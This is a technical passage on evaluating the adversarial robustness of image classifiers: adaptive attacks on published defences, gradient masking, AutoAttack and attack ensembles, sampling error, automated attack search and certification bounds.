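Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes and combines their answers. The defenders had tested it with only 10 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues first changed only the attack's settings. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three runs lowered it to 7%. They then eliminated the remaining 7% with an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

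The Max-Mahalanobis defence needed a different loss. It gives every class a fixed centre $\mu_i$ in the feature space, and the network predicts the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features $g(x)$. The defenders attacked cross-entropy, using the negative distances as logits. The highest of these was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the probabilities were extreme. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised

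$$\|g(x')-\mu_i\|_2^2$$

for each wrong class $i$ in turn, which left less than 0.5%. This is a matching attack on features, and it suits the defence well because the distance to a centre is exactly what decides the class.

The defence based on error-correcting codes combines many small yes-or-no classifiers. Its code applied a sigmoid function, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm before the attack computed its gradient, which caused numerical problems for the attack. The defenders had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, half the colour scale, and had taken the shape of their accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. But an attacker with that budget can turn every image grey, so the reported accuracy was strong evidence of masking. Removing the sigmoid and one of the logarithms and switching to a margin loss brought accuracy at the normal budget below 20%.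 Targeting each wrong class, with five restarts for each, brought it below 5%.

Some of the defenders' adaptive attacks failed because their loss could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. One defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, adds a detector for every class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. After fooling the classifier, the defenders' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the predicted class mattered. For each wrong class in turn, Tramèr and colleagues made the classifier predict that class and then raised the score of its detector alone. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

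A gap in attack success between two losses can also come from a programming choice. The developers of another detector found that PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on more than 32% with the logit margin. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that this version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign, which is the usual choice. The gradient of cross-entropy can be 100,000 times smaller on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one, so the steps were often tiny. The gradient of the margin varies much less. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the difference in success to the missing sign step.

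Two of the defences in the table made adversarial training less effective. One of them, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. With ME-Net and adversarial training combined, accuracy under attack was 32%, compared with over 40% for the same architecture with adversarial training alone. The attack used during training was probably too weak to find the errors the network needed to learn from.

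Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single attack would have been enough for all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Results on ME-Net partly contradict the second conclusion. Croce and Hein's version of AutoAttack for random networks reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ME-Net to 26.3%, lower than the 32% reached by the attack designed by hand. But a standard attack may also leave accuracy far above its true worst-case value, as it did with k-winners-take-all.

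### A leaderboard entry that kept falling

Most image classifiers set the negative values in each layer to zero, whereas a k-winners-take-all network keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, making the logits jump. The developers intended this to make the gradient useless to an attacker, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for one adversarially trained network.

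AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Most of the drop came from Square Attack, which left 20.44% accuracy on its own, while the best of the three gradient attacks left 32.34%. Croce and colleagues had added a flag to AutoAttack for results that may be unreliable, and they treat a large additional drop from a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack as a reason for further testing. They ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered the leaderboard figure to 7.40%.

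Tramèr and colleagues had already gone further with a network from the same defence. They kept cross-entropy as the loss but averaged its gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. Averaging smooths out the jumps and gives the direction in which the loss rises over a wider region. The attack left 0.16% accuracy, again using about two million gradient computations per image. The developers had reported results for attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and had considered transferred adversarial examples the strongest test without gradients.

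RobustBench already held more than 120 evaluations in 2021, and most of its entries have not fallen like this one. The measured robustness of the best networks has risen since Croce and Hein's survey, where the highest AutoAttack figure for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget was 59.53%. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 2026 comparison includes a larger network that kept 70.73% under targeted APGD. This 11-point gain far exceeds the differences between the best current attacks on such networks, so a weaker test is unlikely to explain it.

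### Masking in recent models

Gradient masking still occurs in recent defences such as *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which processes each image in a random way before classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* finds that two existing tests would have given strong evidence against the original evaluation. One was to plot the loss around an image, which revealed an extremely spiky surface with many local minima. Using the same random choice for every prediction made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained. Plain gradient descent therefore had little chance of finding adversarial examples, and randomness was only part of the reason. Averaging gradients deals with the randomness, but getting past the remaining minimum requires changing the loss, the starting points or the part of the defence under attack.

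Masking can also occur in networks without randomness or gradient-blocking operations. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a remarkable degree of masking in fully differentiable models that place a small convolutional network in front of the classifier. The paper also tests ensembles that choose one of several networks at random for each prediction. Standard PGD easily broke such an ensemble when its members had only ordinary training, because one perturbation worked for all of them. PGD was much less effective against an ensemble of more diverse networks, although AutoAttack was effective against it. An attack's success against one random ensemble is therefore weak evidence that it will be strong enough for another.

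*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found masking in a ResNet-20 that classifies images from voting ballots. At a budget of 255/255 the attacker can replace the image completely, so robust accuracy should be zero. Every iterative attack on cross-entropy, including PGD and APGD, left it above zero. PGD with momentum left 16% on one version of the network. On another version, single-step FGSM reached zero although the iterative attacks did not. The researchers noticed the problem because they had included the unlimited budget as a check, and they then refined APGD.

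### Images that people also misread

Stronger attacks may also make a network look less robust than it is. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) argue that some of the remaining failures on CIFAR-10 occur on images that people also misclassify. If a perturbation changes what an image appears to show, a classifier that changes its answer has not made a meaningful error.

The objection lowers the best score a classifier could reasonably get. Suppose 5% of test images have a permitted perturbation that would make most people name another class. A classifier that always agreed with people would then score 95%. A network with a measured robust accuracy of 70% would be robust on at most 74% of the remaining images, so most of its failures would still be real.

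Ambiguous images also cannot easily explain the large drops in accuracy. How many images become ambiguous depends on the dataset and the budget, so they should lower the accuracy of every classifier that labels images roughly as people do. Yet Adv-Interp fell to 36.45% at a budget where another network stayed at 59.53%. Ambiguity matters more when strong networks differ by only a few points, because a new attack may lower accuracy partly by finding images whose class is no longer clear. To learn how often this happens, someone has to look at the altered images as well as count the successful attacks.

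Comparing a robustness claim with human performance can also show that the claim is too good. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence against attackers who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Its developers claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although earlier research had found that changing 25 was enough to change people's answers. An attack that included the defence's pre-processing step in its gradient needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

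## How much attack strength is enough

No number of failed attacks proves that a classifier is robust, so a tester can reasonably stop when further attacks are unlikely to change the conclusion. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, this happens early because the results of the best current attacks differ by only a few images in ten thousand. But on defences with randomness, detectors or unusual final stages, measured accuracy can hold steady through several attacks and then fall by tens of points.

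### Counting an image as broken when any attack succeeds

AutoAttack and other ensembles combine attacks image by image. If $S_a$ is the set of images that the network still classifies correctly after attack $a$, the combined robust accuracy on $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big|\bigcap_a S_a\Big| \ \le\ \min_a \frac{|S_a|}{n}$$

Adding an attack can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. Truly robust images belong to every $S_a$, so the combined figure is still an upper bound on the true value, and it is at least as tight as the bound from any single attack. Including a useless attack therefore wastes computation without loosening the bound.

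An ensemble of attacks gains more over its individual attacks when they break different images. If two attacks each leave 60% robust accuracy, running both could leave anywhere from 60%, if they break the same images, to 20%, if they break entirely different ones.

A tester may even tune an attack on the test images, because an altered image that the network misclassifies is an error however the tester found it. Tuning a classifier on its test images, by contrast, makes it look better than it is.

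A programming error can produce perturbations outside the budget, so the tester should check each altered image again with separate code. If the classifier has random components, a single wrong answer isn't enough to show that an attack worked. A network that randomly misclassifies an unaltered image 10% of the time will almost certainly do so at least once in 100 tries. The tester should therefore classify each final image several times with fresh randomness and average the results.

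### What further attacks still find

Xie and colleagues tested how much their Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which maximises the gap between two output probabilities, improves when combined with other attacks. The best combination was with targeted APGD. It left a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks in the study, by 0.02 to 0.15 points with a median of 0.05. Xie and colleagues report that it took a quarter of the time AutoAttack did.

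They then ran PMA and 16 other gradient attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 networks and counted an image as broken if any of the 17 succeeded. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four of the networks.

| Network | AutoAttack | PMA and targeted APGD | All 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (93.25% on unaltered images) | 70.70 | 70.61 | 70.56 |
| WRN-28-10 (92.16% on unaltered images) | 67.75 | 67.63 | 67.57 |
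| WRN-28-10 (92.44% on unaltered images) | 67.31 | 67.20 | 67.20 |
| Mixed classifier (95.23% on unaltered images) | 68.06 | 67.91 | 67.07 |

On nine of the ten networks, all 17 attacks together lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.07 to 0.18 points. Most of that drop came from the first two attacks, and the other 15 added at most 0.08 points.

The exception was a defence that mixes the outputs of more than one classifier. Its accuracy fell 0.99 points below AutoAttack's figure, and the fifteenth attack, late in the sequence, still made it misclassify eight more images. Different attacks seem to cause different errors in this network, so its true robust accuracy may be noticeably lower than 67.07%.

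When several attacks in a row broke no new images, later attacks did not always fail too. On the WRN-28-10 with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images, the first five attacks reduced accuracy to 67.24%, and the next nine broke no more images. The fifteenth, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, then broke four more. The nine unsuccessful attacks were all untargeted, so they were less varied than one might expect of nine attacks.

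Extra runs are also less useful if they shorten each run. With 100 steps in total, PMA left this WRN-28-10 with 67.33% robust accuracy when it used all the steps in one run, 67.35% when it split them over two runs and 67.65% over five.

### Sampling error

These gaps are tiny. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of 0.05 points is five images. If a network's true robust accuracy is 70%, the standard error from testing it on 10,000 randomly chosen images is

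$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0046$$

or 0.46 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either way. With 1,000 images, which many studies use to save time, the standard error is 1.45 points.

Sampling error matters less when two attacks run on the same network and images, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, of 10,000 images, 15 are broken only by the first attack and 10 only by the second. The difference is 0.05 points, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{25}/10{,}000$, also 0.05 points. A single result like this could easily be due to chance. But PMA with targeted APGD beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks, so its advantage is probably real, though too small to matter for most claims.

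Comparisons between two networks are less certain. If their errors were independent, the difference between two measured accuracies near 70% would have a standard error of 0.65 points. Networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, which reduces the standard error somewhat, but a lead of 0.3 points on a leaderboard is still weak evidence that one network would be more robust on new images, even if the lead were measured with a stronger attack.

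Testing more images reduces sampling error, which can raise or lower the measured accuracy. It doesn't reduce the error from a weak attack, which can only raise the measured accuracy, by the same amount on average no matter how many images the tester uses.

### A million web photographs

Xie and colleagues built their CC1M set from a larger collection of captioned web photographs. They removed dead links and meaningless icons, then compared the images' features in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and kept the million that were most typical by one statistical measure.

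The CC1M images have no labels, so Xie and colleagues measured how often a network's original prediction survived the attack. For five leading ImageNet networks under PMA, this share fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on CC1M, and the networks' ranking changed.

This drop of more than 40 points is far larger than any difference between strong attacks. It shows that predictions are much less stable on unfamiliar images, but it does not measure how often an attacker could turn a right answer into a wrong one, so it does not mean that the ImageNet figures are wrong by 40 points. Many web photographs may show nothing that belongs to any of the thousand ImageNet classes. The network still has to choose a class, perhaps by a margin so narrow that a small perturbation can change the choice, and neither the old prediction nor the new one need be correct. Xie and colleagues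 acknowledge the mismatch between the two sets of images.

AutoAttack would have needed several months for the full set, so they ran it only on a random subset, which they describe as 10,000 images. It left the five networks 0.10 to 0.76 points below PMA. The largest gap was again on a mixed classifier. (All but one of the printed figures are multiples of 0.02 points, which would fit a subset of 5,000 images better.)

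### Measuring attacks against the best known result

An ensemble of attacks can miss errors, and its score doesn't show how many. One way to estimate the number is to run many attacks and keep the best result for each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this with 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 queries per image.

One study recorded the smallest successful perturbation each attack found for each image, instead of using a single perturbation budget. For attacks that need a fixed budget, such as APGD, it searched for the smallest budget at which the attack worked. The results give a curve of robust accuracy at every budget.

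The area under this curve is the average size of the smallest perturbations found, with zero for images that the network gets wrong from the start. Suppose two attacks give these results on four images, in colour levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 8.50 |
| Second attack | 5 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 8.75 |
| Best for each image | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8.00 |

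The optimality index compares an attack's area $A$ with the area $A^*$ for the best result on each image:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the accuracy on unaltered images and $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the best results break every image. In the example, $\rho_0$ is 1 and $\epsilon_0$ is 12. The first attack's index is $3.5/4$, or 87.5%, and the second's is 81.25%. Together, they reach 100%.

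No attack reached an average index of 100% in any norm. Targeted APGD scored highest under the maximum norm, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The best attack under the $\ell_2$ norm on CIFAR-10 reached only 92.9%. Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining attacks can improve robustness tests.

They also found that the same attack can be strong in one software library and weak in another. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all colour values, APGD scored about 91% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in a library called ART. By default, ART ran the attack from five starting points at each budget instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying smaller budgets.

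On ImageNet under the maximum norm, the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy by default, scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which used DLR, scored 97.0%. The loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10. A gap between published attacks may therefore come from their code or settings rather than their losses.

### Dividing a fixed number of queries

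Giving every attack the same number of queries wastes computation on attacks that stop improving early. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used the optimality index to decide how many queries each attack should get.

Scionis and colleagues' pool contained seven methods that search for the smallest successful perturbation. One was an adapted APGD, which shrinks the permitted region after a success and expands it after a failure. They ran it with cross-entropy and with DLR. Each method could also try nine target classes, and most could restart from five random points, with at most 1,000 queries per run. The study covered 30 networks, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. They chose the allocation on 17 networks and tested it on the other 13.

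The allocation procedure is greedy. It starts with no attacks and compares every permitted way to give one run more queries, in multiples of 100. It selects the increase that raises the average index most per added query, then repeats the process until the total runs out or no increase raises the index. For example, if 400 queries for one attack would raise the index by 2 points and 100 queries for another would raise it by 0.8, the procedure selects the 100-query increase because it gains 0.008 points per query instead of 0.005. The procedure does not guarantee the best allocation, but trying every combination would take far too long.

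Scionis and colleagues built ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue only if necessary. The largest ensembles divided their queries as follows:

| Norm | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1,100 | 1,800 | 9,100 |
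| Maximum norm | 3,200 | 4,300 | 4,500 |

Cross-entropy and DLR both stayed in the attack pool under all three norms, so neither loss made the other redundant. Cross-entropy is too weak to use alone, but it finds perturbations that the other attacks in the pool miss.

Under the maximum norm, the procedure gave 8,700 queries to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs, but Xie and colleagues found that a targeted attack worked best with PMA. The two studies used different measures. Xie and colleagues counted errors at one perturbation budget and ignored the computation needed to attack nine targets, while Scionis and colleagues rewarded small perturbations and divided each gain by the computation it required.

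The next table shows on how many of the 13 held-out networks the 12,000-query ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack. A positive average difference means that the ensemble left the networks with lower accuracy than AutoAttack did at the standard budget.

| Norm | Index over all budgets | Accuracy at the standard budget | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points |
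| $\ell_2$ | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| Maximum norm | 10 | 5 | −0.2 points |

In the usual leaderboard test, which uses the maximum norm at one budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and took less computation. It skips images it has already broken, so it averaged at most 6,691 queries per image on any of these networks. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, so its index is approximate, and differences of a tenth of a point in the index mean little.

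An attack that is strong enough in one norm may be too weak in another. AutoAttack was much less reliable in the $\ell_2$ norm. On one ImageNet network trained for the maximum norm, it left accuracy at 20.3% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, while the new ensembles left it at 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000.

The average index on the held-out networks was within 0.4 points of the average on the networks used for the allocation, so the procedure had not simply adapted to those networks. But most of the 30 networks use some form of adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the ensembles would work against a new kind of defence.

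The index also depends on the pool, because a score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better. All the attacks in this pool follow gradients of the classifier's own output, and none matches the logits or features of a guide image. Every attack in such a pool might find only large perturbations on the generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues broke by matching, and the best of them would still score close to 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully test defences that obscure gradients.

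One suggestion is to reject weak defences early with the ensemble that uses the fewest queries. More queries can only lower a network's curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, it will still be below it when the new defence gets 12,000 queries of the same test. This is safe when the gap is large, as between two CIFAR-10 networks at 36.0% and 66.7%. It is less safe when the curves are close, because a different attack might lower the older defence's curve by more.

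### Searching for an attack automatically

A fixed ensemble runs the same attacks on every defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool that assembles a new attack for each defence from known parts. It chooses an attack algorithm and its settings, a loss, and changes to the network that make its gradient easier to follow.

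The possible losses are cross-entropy, the margin, the true class's score alone, DLR and logit matching. The tool can use targeted or untargeted versions, and it offers a choice between logits and probabilities for every loss except cross-entropy. For logit matching, the guide is normally a random image from the target class.

The tool starts its search by altering the network. It tries removing layers that may obstruct the attack and replacing operations that have no useful gradient, then keeps the version on which APGD with cross-entropy works best. It uses this version only to find perturbations and checks every result on the original network.

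The tool next tries 64 attacks on 100 images and keeps the best quarter of the attacks. It doubles the number of images, keeps the best quarter again, and continues until one attack remains. It then runs this attack on the whole test set and starts a new search on the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This usually produces a sequence of three attacks.

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. On ten of them, the tool lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The table shows some of the largest and smallest differences, in per cent. The budget was 4/255 for k-winners-take-all, 0.03 for the defence that rejects uncertain images and 8/255 for the others.

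| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 59.53 | 59.51 |
| Feature scattering | 36.74 | 37.11 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation with random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91 | 63.56 |
| The same, with ten or more times as long for each attack | 64.91 | 17.70 |
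| Rejection of uncertain images, three attacks | 77.64 | 39.54 |
| Rejection of uncertain images, eight attacks | 77.64 | 26.87 |

On five leading defences based on adversarial training, the tool improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points. It helped mainly on defences that hide gradients, use randomness or reject suspicious images. AutoAttack was not built to test detectors, so its high robustness figure for the defence that rejects uncertain images is unsurprising.

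The results for k-winners-take-all show that a stable score can be misleading. With the usual time limit, the results of the automated search and AutoAttack agreed to within 1.35 points, even though the two methods chose their attacks differently. With up to 30 seconds per image, the search found NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at many random points, and accuracy fell by another 46 points.

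Of the more than 70 attacks the search chose, only one used logit matching. It was an untargeted version computed from probabilities, used against a defence with a detector. It was the second of three attacks that together lowered accuracy to 3.04%, compared with 6.17% under AutoAttack, and Yao and colleagues do not report how much it contributed. That the search chose matching only once is weak evidence against it, because each search tried 64 of a very large number of possible attacks, and few of the defences resembled the generative classifier on which matching had worked best.

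The tool can't replace an expert. Attacks that Tramèr and colleagues had already designed by hand left two of the defences with 0.16% and 0% accuracy, while the automated search left them with 2.31% and 3.07%. For the first defence, Yao and colleagues had removed NES from the search options to see whether the tool could find an alternative.

### A test procedure for a new defence

No single check is sufficient, but each of the following can expose a weakness that others miss. They are roughly in order of cost.

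A tester can start with cross-entropy, a margin loss and targeted runs, all using an optimiser that reduces its step size automatically. PMA with targeted APGD is a good choice in the maximum norm when compute is limited, and AutoAttack makes the result comparable with the leaderboard. If one loss leaves much lower accuracy than another, the defence may be distorting the gradient and needs closer study. Agreement between losses is much weaker evidence about the defence. Attacks on the logit-squeezing network, for example, needed more restarts.

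The tester next doubles the number of steps, then the number of restarts, and records how many new images each increase breaks. A workable rule on 10,000 images is to continue until two successive doublings each break fewer than ten new images, or 0.1 percentage points, which is well below the sampling error. Steps and restarts need separate tests because more steps may not help a run that is stuck, and runs that are too short may still fail with more restarts.

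This rule can stop too early when only a few starting points lead to an error. It helps to run every restart on all the images and count the images that only one run broke. If there are many, there are probably others that no run has broken. The rule also fails when every run misses the same errors, as the 46-point drop on k-winners-take-all shows.

Testing larger budgets can reveal an attack that isn't working properly. Robust accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one. With an unlimited budget it should reach zero, and Cinà and colleagues treat anything higher as a sign of a misapplied attack. An attack can pass this check and still be weak at the budget used in the evaluation, as PGD was against the four defences with imbalanced gradients that Ma and colleagues examined.

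The full curve also helps compare defences, since one may be stronger at small budgets and another at large ones. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack and NES can reveal a misleading gradient by breaking many images that the gradient attacks missed. Failing to break many more images is weaker evidence that the gradient is sound, because the gradient-free attack may have had too few queries. On k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack included Square Attack with its usual 5,000 queries and left robust accuracy at 64.91%, while the slower NES attack reduced it to 17.70%.

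Any defence that changes more than the training needs an adaptive attack. The tester works out how the defence reaches its final decision, finds the steps that obstruct the gradient, and chooses a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. If a detector can reject the image, the loss has to include the detector. If the final stage is hard to optimise, it may help to match the logits or features of a guide image instead. An automated search can try many combinations of standard attack components first, but it can find only attacks built from the components its designers included.

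The strength of an adaptive attack also depends on its designer's skill, and defenders have little incentive to break their own work. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, all of which had come with an adaptive attack that was too weak. An independent tester with the code and enough time is a better safeguard than a longer list of standard attacks.

The checks so far can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas certification gives a lower bound. One method calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network could take under any permitted perturbation. If the lowest possible logit for an image's true class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no attack on that image can succeed.

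These ranges are often too wide because the method does not account for how units vary together. Suppose one unit has the value $1+t$ and another has the value $t$, where the attacker can choose any $t$ between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 1, but using only their separate ranges, 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, gives a range of 0 to 2 for the difference. Such errors grow over many layers, so failure to certify an image does not mean that it has an adversarial example.

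If attacks leave 60% accuracy and certification proves 35%, the true robust accuracy lies between them, and the 25-point gap may come from weak attacks, a loose proof or both. When the gap is small, like the 0.64 points on the MNIST network, even a perfect attack could change the result very little. Certification also helps find errors, because an attack that succeeds on a certified image within the certified budget reveals a mistake in the attack, the proof or the code. But a certificate covers only the norm and budget it was calculated for, and most networks on the leaderboard have no useful certificate at the standard budget.
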